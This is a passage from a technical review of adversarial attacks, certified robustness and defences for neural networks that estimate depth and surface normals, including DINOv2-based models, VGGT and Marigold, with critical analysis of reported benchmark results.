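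None of these attacks was designed for the defence. The white-box attacks did use the retrained network's own gradients, which is a fair start, since adversarial training adds no processing step that an attack would have to get around. But two results suggest that the attacks missed more damaging perturbations:

- Auto-PGD is usually stronger than PGD, but at a budget of 0.1 it caused an error of 0.93 metres on the defended Monodepth2, while PGD caused 1.53.
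- Perturbations computed on the pseudo-label network caused an error of 0.29 metres on the two-view network, slightly more than the 0.25 metres from the attack on that network itself. An attacker with the gradients should do at least as well as one without them.

The second difference is small and could be chance. A tailored attack would use many more steps and random starts, and would try kinds of attack that the training left out. The training attack only made the car seem farther away, and the published errors don't separate shifts away from the camera from shifts toward it. In the street tests the perturbation was always on the object, but Chen and colleagues later changed a car's predicted depth with printed objects placed beside it.

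### Masking pixels that matter little

An older defence changes the input instead of the weights. In 2019, Hu and Okatani used a second network to predict which pixels matter for depth, and masked out the rest before estimating depth. Noise on the masked pixels then has no effect. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* lists the extra network as a drawback. It also cites a warning by Athalye and colleagues that defences which transform the input largely rely on hiding useful gradients from the attacker. An attacker who knows about the mask can compute gradients through both networks and put the noise on the remaining pixels. Newer input-processing defences for DINOv2, such as *Dithering Defense* (2026), may have the same weakness.

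### A guarantee for a label and for a number

The error found by an attack is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a certificate gives an upper bound that no attack within the budget can exceed.

For a classifier, the certificate concerns one event, a change of label. Randomised smoothing, the usual method for large networks, classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this label cannot change as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length is below

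R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the share of copies with the winning label, p_B is an upper bound on the share with any other label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, R is 1.28σ.

A depth estimate has no label to preserve, so a certificate must include a tolerance τ:

|g(x + p) − g(x)| ≤ τ for every p with length at most R,

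where g is the smoothed network. A certificate of 0.5 metres and one of 5 metres for the same car can both be valid, with different radii. As with success criteria for attacks, someone has to decide how large a change matters.

The majority vote also has to be replaced, most simply by the average prediction over the noisy copies. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies this to networks that predict paths and notes that it requires no retraining. But if outputs have no limit, one extreme prediction can move the average arbitrarily far. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues therefore discard a share α of the predictions at each end before averaging. In their example, each of 50 noisy predictions has a 90% chance of being within the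 tolerance. Discarding 20% at each end raises the guaranteed chance for the final answer to 99%.

Their certificate is a statement about probability, using a definition from Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*. Under any perturbation within the radius, each output must stay within its tolerance with at least a chosen probability P. For a single noisy prediction, without trimming, the radius is

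R = min over outputs i of σ·(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

where pᵢ is a lower bound on the share of noisy predictions within the tolerance for output i. With one output and P at 50%, this equals the radius for a classifier with two labels, "within tolerance" and "outside it".

### Rotated digits and faces

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (July 2026), Zhang and Frank object that counting predictions inside and outside a region ignores how quickly the output changes. They centre their certificate on the smoothed prediction, which is the one the user receives, whereas earlier certificates are centred on the original network's prediction.

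The simplest version uses only C, the variance of the network's predictions under the noise. A perturbation of length R moves the centre of the noise, which changes how likely each noisy image is. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the change in the average:

shift ≤ √C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1).

Setting the shift equal to τ gives R = σ·√(ln(1 + τ²/C)). If G is the length of the smoothed network's gradient, the bound becomes

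shift ≤ √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G.

For short perturbations, the first term now grows with the square of R instead of in proportion to it, and the second uses the measured slope instead of the worst slope the variance allows. Suppose a car's predicted distance has a standard deviation of 1 metre under noise with σ = 0.25, G is 1 metre per unit of perturbation length, and the tolerance is 0.5 metres. The certified radius is 0.12 using the variance alone and 0.17 using the gradient as well.

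Zhang and Frank tested a further version that also uses the average prediction and known limits on the output. The network had to predict the angle of rotation of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, with a tolerance of 10°. The mean certified radius was 0.210, against 0.120 for α-smoothing and 0.090 for their own method without the gradient. A perturbation of length 0.210, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 2 levels out of 255. For 95% of the digits, the prediction was within 10° of the truth and had a certified radius of at least 0.15.

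They also certified the ages that a pretrained network estimated from 100 face photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. The mean radius was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of the faces. But the best noise level was σ = 0.75, about 190 colour levels, which would hide most of a face. A predictor that returned nearly the same age for everyone would also have a large radius.

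The guarantee is also approximate, because the variance and gradient are estimated from random samples and the confidence intervals around them are exact only as the number of samples tends to infinity. When Zhang and Frank ran PGD against 100 certified digits, it found perturbations within the certified radius that broke the tolerance for two of them, which they attribute to estimation error. For 80 others, PGD succeeded only with perturbations longer than the certified radius, and for the remaining 18 it found none up to a length of 5. Over the 82 digits where it succeeded, the perturbations were on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius.

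### From one number to a depth map

Nobody appears to have published a robustness certificate for a full depth map, and probably nobody has for a surface-normal map either. The nearest equivalent is for segmentation. SegCertify, by Fischer and colleagues, certifies each pixel's category separately and abstains where no category is common enough among the predictions on noisy copies of the image. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on this method.

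A depth version would probably have to abstain too. The probabilistic certificate takes the smallest radius over all outputs, and a 640 by 480 depth map has 307,200 outputs. At the edge of a car, noise can switch a pixel's predicted depth between that of the car and that of the road behind it. If only 60% of the pixel's noisy predictions are within the tolerance and P is 80%, that one pixel leaves the whole map without a certificate. Averaging the predictions would place the pixel in the empty space between car and road, while a median would usually give one of the two depths. For all the pixel certificates to hold together with 99% confidence, the simplest correction allows each an error probability of about 3 in 100 million.

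The size of the image causes another problem. Changing every colour value of a 640 by 480 image by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 30, while the certified radius in the car example is 0.17. If the change is spread evenly, that radius allows each value to move by less than a twentieth of a colour level, because the limit per value is the radius divided by 960, the square root of the number of values. The limit is higher for an attack on a few pixels, but even an attack on a single colour value could change it by only 43 levels, far less than a printed patch needs.

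More noise would increase the radius, but it can also make depth predictions less accurate. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, found that heavy noise raised the clean RMSE of a small DINOv2 depth network on NYUv2 from 0.55 to 0.79, even after a diffusion model had removed the noise. Sampling is also slow. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies per face. At 15 milliseconds per prediction, processing that many copies of one camera frame would take 75 seconds.

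Surface normals would need one more step, because the average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. If the average at a pixel has length ℓ and a certificate guarantees that it moves by at most s, with s below ℓ, its direction can turn by at most arcsin(s/ℓ). For s = 0.2, this limit is 13° when the noisy normals nearly align and ℓ is 0.9, but 42° when they scatter and ℓ is 0.3. The certificate would be weakest at edges and on small structures, where the noisy normals are likely to vary most.

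## Attacks on foundation models that predict depth and normals

Most of the networks in the preceding experiments learned depth or normals from one dataset of streets or rooms. Current estimators start from a large network that has already learned from millions of varied photographs. Starting this way makes the estimates more accurate, but many of these large networks are public, so attackers can download the part of the estimator that performs most of its computation.

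### One public encoder behind many tasks

Many depth models build on the encoder DINOv2, a vision transformer that cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and represents each square by a list of numbers, called a token. Every layer updates each token with information from the others, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. The tokens of the last layer are the features, and a small output network, the head, turns them into depth. DINOv2 comes in several sizes, including ViT-S, with 21 million parameters and 384 numbers per token, and ViT-B, with 85 million and 768.

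Developers can freeze the encoder and train only the head, or continue training the encoder too. Some developers instead start from an image generator, as Marigold does with Stable Diffusion. The generator turns random noise into an image in repeated steps, and retraining makes it produce a depth or normal map instead.

A frozen encoder passes the same features to every head, so noise that ruins the features affects every task that uses them. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked encoders this way without using any head or label. Let z₀ be the features of the original image, z those of the altered image, and μ the average features over a set of training images. The attack runs PGD to

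minimise cos(z − μ, z₀ − μ).

Subtracting μ is necessary because the features of some encoders lie far from zero. Without the subtraction, any two images have a high cosine similarity for these encoders, so the cosine is a poor measure of how much the attack has changed the features.

The table gives results for DINOv2 ViT-S on PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs. All the perturbations have a root-mean-square size of about 2.6 levels on the 0–255 scale.

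| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Class label | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Segmentation map | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Features of the image squares | 0.1% | 11.6% |

Noise aimed at the segmentation map left 40.6% of the class labels correct. Noise aimed at the features did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task.

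Adapting the encoder to a new task protects against noise computed on the public version only if the developer retrains the whole encoder. Pulfer and colleagues computed noise on the public DINOv2 and applied it to adapted classifiers. Accuracy under attack was 10.4% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and 92.4% with full retraining. If depth networks behave the same way, a network with a frozen DINOv2 is vulnerable to noise from the public encoder, and a fully retrained one is much less vulnerable. Full retraining helps little if the developer publishes the new weights, because an attacker can compute the noise on those instead.

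### Attacking features, attention or the depth output

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, tested attacks on DINOv2 depth networks with NYUv2 images. One attack pushes the encoder's output features away from their clean values. Another changes the attention weights in the last layer by minimising the sum of A·A′ over all pairs of tokens, where A holds the weights for the original image and A′ those for the altered one.

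Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so lowering this product moves attention to tokens that previously received little. For a token that splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two others, the product is 0.68 before the attack and 0.26 if the attack changes the split to 0.1 and 0.9. The product also has a gradient at the unaltered image. An attack on features needs a random start because the distance between clean and altered features has no gradient there.

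Silva and colleagues ran 250 steps per image and also tried combining both losses. As printed, the combined formula would reward the attack for keeping the features close to their clean values, so a minus sign is probably missing. They compared these attacks with DepthPGD, an existing method that runs PGD on the predicted depth itself. The table gives RMSE in metres at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | ViT-S | ViT-B |
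|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Features | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Attention | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Features and attention | 1.46 | 1.34 |
| Depth output (DepthPGD) | 2.60 | 2.74 |

DepthPGD, which attacks the depth output, did the most damage. The attention attack raised error 48% as much as DepthPGD did on ViT-S and 39% as much on ViT-B, and the feature attack raised it 45% and 27% as much. The larger encoder, ViT-B, therefore looks more robust than ViT-S to attacks on its features but less robust to an attack on depth.

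For segmentation, Silva and colleagues found no such gap. The attention attack reduced the mIoU of a ViT-S network from 42% to 0.8%, while an attack designed for segmentation reduced it to 1.0%. Part of the difference between tasks comes from the metrics, because an mIoU near zero can't fall much further, while RMSE can keep rising.

The change in predicted depth also depends on the direction in which the features move. Suppose a head computes depth as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a token. The depth changes most if the features move in the direction of those weights. A change of the same length in a random direction typically has only about 1/28 of the effect, since √768 is about 28. An attack on the encoder alone doesn't use these weights. This matters more for depth, where the error is measured by its size, than for class labels, where almost any large change in the features will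 produce a wrong label.

Silva and colleagues argue that attention is the better target for depth because depth depends on spatial relations between parts of the image. The results for ViT-B support this, but for ViT-S the two attacks differ by only 6 centimetres, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs.

### The same kind of network, with errors from 0.6 to 6.4 metres

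Two papers on defences also report attacks on DINOv2 depth networks on NYUv2, with very different results. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* reports that ten steps of PGD at 8/255 raised the RMSE of a ViT-B network from 0.396 to 0.645 metres. *Dithering Defense* reports that 50 steps at a smaller budget of 3/255 raised the RMSE of a ViT-S network from 0.55 to 6.41 metres.

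Encoder size can't explain a tenfold gap, because DepthPGD did about equal damage to ViT-S and ViT-B. The number of steps may explain some of it. The papers also differ, or may differ, in the loss, the head and the treatment of colour values. Whatever the cause, the ten-step attack must have missed far more damaging perturbations, so a defence tested against it faced a weak attack.

An error of 6.41 metres means the attack must have made much of each room look several metres too far away, because underestimating a depth can't cause an error larger than the depth itself, and few surfaces in NYUv2 rooms are more than 6 metres away. The attack was also much worse than removing most of the information from the image. When clean images were reduced to a pattern of black and white dots, a classifier on the same encoder got only 5% of labels right, but the same depth network had an RMSE of 1.85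 metres. The attention attack by Silva and colleagues caused a smaller error than this, 1.50 metres.

### Averaging features from shifted images

The defence in *Test-Time Defense* needs no training. It works as follows:

1. Shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to d, both horizontally and vertically. With d = 3 this gives 49 copies, including the original.
2. Run each copy through the encoder.
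3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and shift it back, so that all the maps line up.
4. Average the maps, reduce the result to its normal size and pass it to the depth head.

Each shift places the noise differently on the encoder's grid of squares, so the noise's effect should vary from copy to copy, while the scene's features should stay similar. If the effects on N copies were unrelated, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √N, or to 14% with 49 copies.

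In a ViT-S classifier, the effects on different copies had a measured average correlation of 0.36 in the last layer, under an attack that took the shifts into account. The formula for correlated gradients from the multi-task experiments also applies here. With 49 copies at that correlation, averaging leaves about 61% of the effect.

In the headline depth result, the defence reversed 68.3% of the damage, as measured by squared relative error. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters for ViT-B.

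| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Damage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.396 m | 0.645 m | 0.564 m | 32.5% |
| AbsRel | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.155 | 19.1% |
| Squared relative error | 0.061 | 0.383 | 0.163 | 68.3% |

Squared relative error gives most weight to the pixels with the largest errors, particularly on near surfaces. The defence evidently removed many extreme errors and left most of the ordinary ones. On ViT-L, a larger encoder, the defence recovered 47.3% by squared relative error but only 5.7% by AbsRel.

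The researchers report a test against an attacker who knew about the defence, but only for image classification, not for depth. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 46.4% without the defence and 55.2% with it. When the attack followed the gradient through every shifted copy, accuracy was 52.4%, so about two thirds of the gain remained.

They also argue that the defence makes informed attacks impractical because memory use rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for a single image, but many graphics cards have that much memory. An attacker could also compute the average features first and then trace the gradient through one copy at a time, which takes longer but needs far less memory.

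Results for segmentation suggest that the defence would help little against a stronger attack. Under SegPGD at 8/255, it raised the mIoU of a street-scene network only from 0.4% to 2.3%, even though the attack was not adapted to the defence.

### Dithering the input

*Dithering Defense* dithers the image before it reaches the encoder. Dithering goes through the pixels row by row, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels that it has not yet reached. With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the neighbours become darker by a total of 27.5 to compensate. This preserves average colours but destroys the exact pattern of an attacker's noise. An optional blur then smooths out the resulting dots.

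The researchers attacked the ViT-S depth network with PGD and with SIA, an attack designed to survive image processing. SIA makes several copies of the image, alters random blocks in each by flipping, rotating, resizing or adding noise, and follows the average gradient. The table gives RMSE in metres at a perturbation budget of 3/255.

| Processing | No attack | PGD | SIA | SIA, informed attacker |
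|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 | – |
| Blur only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 3 levels and blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5 levels | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.96 |

PGD did more damage than SIA when there was no defence, but less against any of these defences. Blur alone removed most of the damage, and dithering to three levels before the blur lowered the error under SIA by a further 12 centimetres. With dithering and blur together, the error on clean images was 0.68 metres instead of 0.55.

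The clean error matters because a network can be stable under attack and still predict badly. With dithering to only two levels and no blur, the RMSE was 1.76 metres on clean images and 1.77 under each of the attacks. The attacks added almost no error because the dithering had already ruined the network's predictions.

The last column covers attackers who knew about the dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the informed attack computes gradients as if rounding left the image unchanged. The researchers tried ten settings, varying the number of levels and whether the attack rounded the image at every step or at about half of them, and reported the worst result.

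Two details suggest that this attack was weak. With three levels and blur, the informed attacker caused a slightly smaller error than the uninformed one (0.79 against 0.80 metres). An informed attacker can use the simpler attack too, so the search must have missed perturbations at least as damaging as the uninformed attacker's. In the five of the ten settings that rounded at every step, the attack barely worked even without a defence. A classifier on the undefended encoder still got 91.6% of labels right, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA.

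The paper's description of the informed attack also leaves out the blur, which is easy to differentiate, so an attacker could include it exactly. The depth results therefore show that dithering with blur resists several standard attacks and one attempt to adapt them to this defense. An attack that accounted for every processing step and approximated the dithering better might do much more damage.

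### Ordinary changes and worst-case changes

The same experiments show how the depth network copes with changes that nobody has optimised. Its RMSE on clean images was 0.55 metres, and other changes to the image had these effects:

| Change to the image | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | 0.56 m |
| JPEG compression | 0.57 m |
| Converted to grey | 0.59 m |
| Blurred | 0.68 m |
| Turned upside down | 0.95 m |
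| Rotated | 1.16 m |
| PGD, at most 3 levels per colour value | 6.41 m |

Rotating a room changes almost every pixel by far more than 3 levels, but raised the error only about a tenth as much as PGD did. Pulfer and colleagues found the same pattern in classification, where a DINOv2 classifier kept at least 87.9% accuracy under each of eleven ordinary edits but fell to 0% under attack. A benchmark that changes lighting, materials or camera position can show which scenes a model handles badly, but a good result on it is weak evidence of how the model will respond to optimised noise.

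The upside-down result also bears on the older finding that Monodepth2 tended to predict near surfaces at the bottom of a street image, whatever appeared there. The DINOv2 network was clearly worse on upside-down rooms, though still far better than on images with almost no usable content. It probably depends less on vertical position than Monodepth2 did, but only a test on street images could settle that.

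Mirroring an image after PGD had altered it reduced the error from 6.41 to 2.12 metres, because the perturbation's effect depends on its exact spatial arrangement. With SIA, an attack designed to withstand such changes, mirroring reduced the error only from 4.11 to 3.91 metres. If an attack fails after a simple transformation, the reason may therefore be only that the attacker did not plan for it.

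### VGGT and the collapsing point cloud

Song and colleagues trained a generator that adds noise to photographs of a scene to pull VGGT's predicted cloud of 3D points towards a single point. The generator exchanges information between the photographs so that the noise in each one reinforces the noise in the others. Without this exchange, the attack grew weaker as the number of photographs increased. With 32 photographs, VGGT partly recovered the scene, presumably because the noise was no longer consistent across views.

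The Chamfer distance between the point clouds from the clean and altered photographs measured the damage. It is the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, averaged in both directions. It therefore measures how far the attack moved the output rather than the output's error against ground truth.

| Perturbation | 1 photograph, COCO | 8 photographs, CO3D | 25 photographs, LLFF |
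|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| One fixed pattern | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1.54 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| Generator | 1.57 | 2.01 | 1.91 |

COCO contains everyday photographs, CO3D views of single objects, and LLFF views of whole scenes. Song and colleagues write that the generator did best in every configuration, but PGD was slightly ahead on 25 LLFF photographs. The generator's main advantage is its speed, at 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene compared with 25 to 200 seconds for the step-by-step search.

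On LLFF, random noise had half the effect of the strongest attack, although they call its effect negligible. The Chamfer distance also has a ceiling for attacks of this type, because once all the points have collapsed onto one spot, it depends only on the original scene. That may be why PGD and the generator score so similarly.

Chamfer distance without alignment also fails to separate errors in scale from errors in shape. If the attack shrank the scene evenly to a tenth of its size, the distance would be large, even though scaling the point cloud back up would restore it perfectly. The published pictures show badly damaged shapes, so the attack did more than change the scale, but the distances alone don't measure how much more.

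The noise was also fairly strong. The image quality that Song and colleagues report corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels, three times the size Pulfer and colleagues used. The limit on the change to any single colour value must therefore have been at least that high.

The generator learned only from the point cloud, but its noise also damaged VGGT's depth maps and camera positions, which come from the same encoder. Song and colleagues illustrate the damage to depth but report no depth error, so it cannot be compared with the NYUv2 results above.

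### Normals: a small change that helps

None of these experiments on DINOv2 and VGGT measured surface normals. The best evidence of how sensitive current normal estimators are comes from *Poppy* (Kim, Chakkera and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for improving them. The method uses a camera that records the polarisation of light, the direction in which light waves vibrate. The tilt of a surface affects how strongly and in what direction reflected light is polarised, so the recording contains information about normals that an ordinary photograph lacks.

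*Poppy* leaves the weights of the normal network alone and changes its input:

1. Add an offset, initially tiny, to the colour values of the photograph.
2. Run the network on the result to get a normal map.
3. Calculate the polarisation that these normals would cause, and compare it with the recording.
4. Propagate the mismatch back through the network to the image, and adjust the offset to reduce it.
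5. Repeat for 100 steps. After step 50, also adjust the predicted normals directly.

This procedure differs from a gradient attack only in its goal and in adjusting the normals directly. Kim and colleagues applied it to Marigold and Lotus-2, which both build on image generators, and to MoGe-2, which predicts normals in a single pass. The table gives mean angular errors on objects with known shapes.

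| Network | Synthetic, before | Synthetic, after | Real, before | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 21.0° | 15.6° | 18.2° | 15.3° |
| Lotus-2 | 16.5° | 12.3° | 14.7° | 12.7° |
| MoGe-2 | 14.1° | 10.9° | 13.1° | 12.3° |

Kim and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the change in the image. They set no limit on the size of that change, but their settings imply a rough one. Adam, the optimiser they used, usually moves a value by no more than its learning rate per step. For MoGe-2 that rate was 0.00001 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so the limit over 100 steps is about a quarter of a level on a scale from 0 to 255. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase most of that change. The corresponding limits are about 2.6 levels for Marigold and 13 for Lotus-2.

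This is evidence of sensitivity, but it isn't an attack. The offset brings the normals closer to the truth by using measurements of the real surface that the network didn't have. An attacker would look for the offset that increases the angular error most. For small changes, reversing an offset's sign reverses its effect, so if a tiny offset can improve a network's normals by several degrees, a tiny offset can probably also harm them. Measuring how much harm is possible within 8/255 would require a separate experiment, and the improvements above don't set an upper limit on it.

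In one case, on the PISR dataset of real, shiny objects, the offset increased the error in MoGe-2's normals, even though the procedure reduced the polarisation mismatch. Kim and colleagues attribute this to strong perspective in the photographs, which their calculation does not account for.

They also measured how changing a single pixel affects the normal map. In all three networks, the effect spread across much of the map. This agrees with the depth experiments in which noise or objects beside a target changed its predicted distance. An attacker therefore wouldn't have to alter the surface whose normals they want to change.

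The method also shows that gradient attacks on these estimators are practical. An attacker could replace the polarisation mismatch with the angular loss, reverse its sign so that the optimisation increases the error, and add a perturbation budget. At 768 by 768 pixels, 100 steps of the method took 57 seconds and 13 gigabytes of memory for MoGe-2, 99 seconds and 35 gigabytes for Marigold, and 173 seconds and 67 gigabytes for Lotus-2. The networks built on image generators need more time and memory, but one large graphics card is enough for any of the three.

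Some newer normal estimators may have a weakness that comes from how they represent surfaces. *Reprojection-Guided 3D Gaussian Splatting Diffusion for Weakly Supervised Single-Image Normal Estimation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents an object by many small, soft-edged ellipsoids and takes the shortest axis of each as the surface normal. This axis is stable for a flat ellipsoid, but if the two shortest axes have almost the same length, say 1.00 and 0.99, a small change in the image could swap their order and turn the normal by 90 degrees. Such a network would have a decision boundary like a classifier's, even though its output is continuous. The method blends this normal with a second estimate, which might make the jump smaller. An attack could test this by targeting ellipsoids whose two shortest axes are nearly equal.
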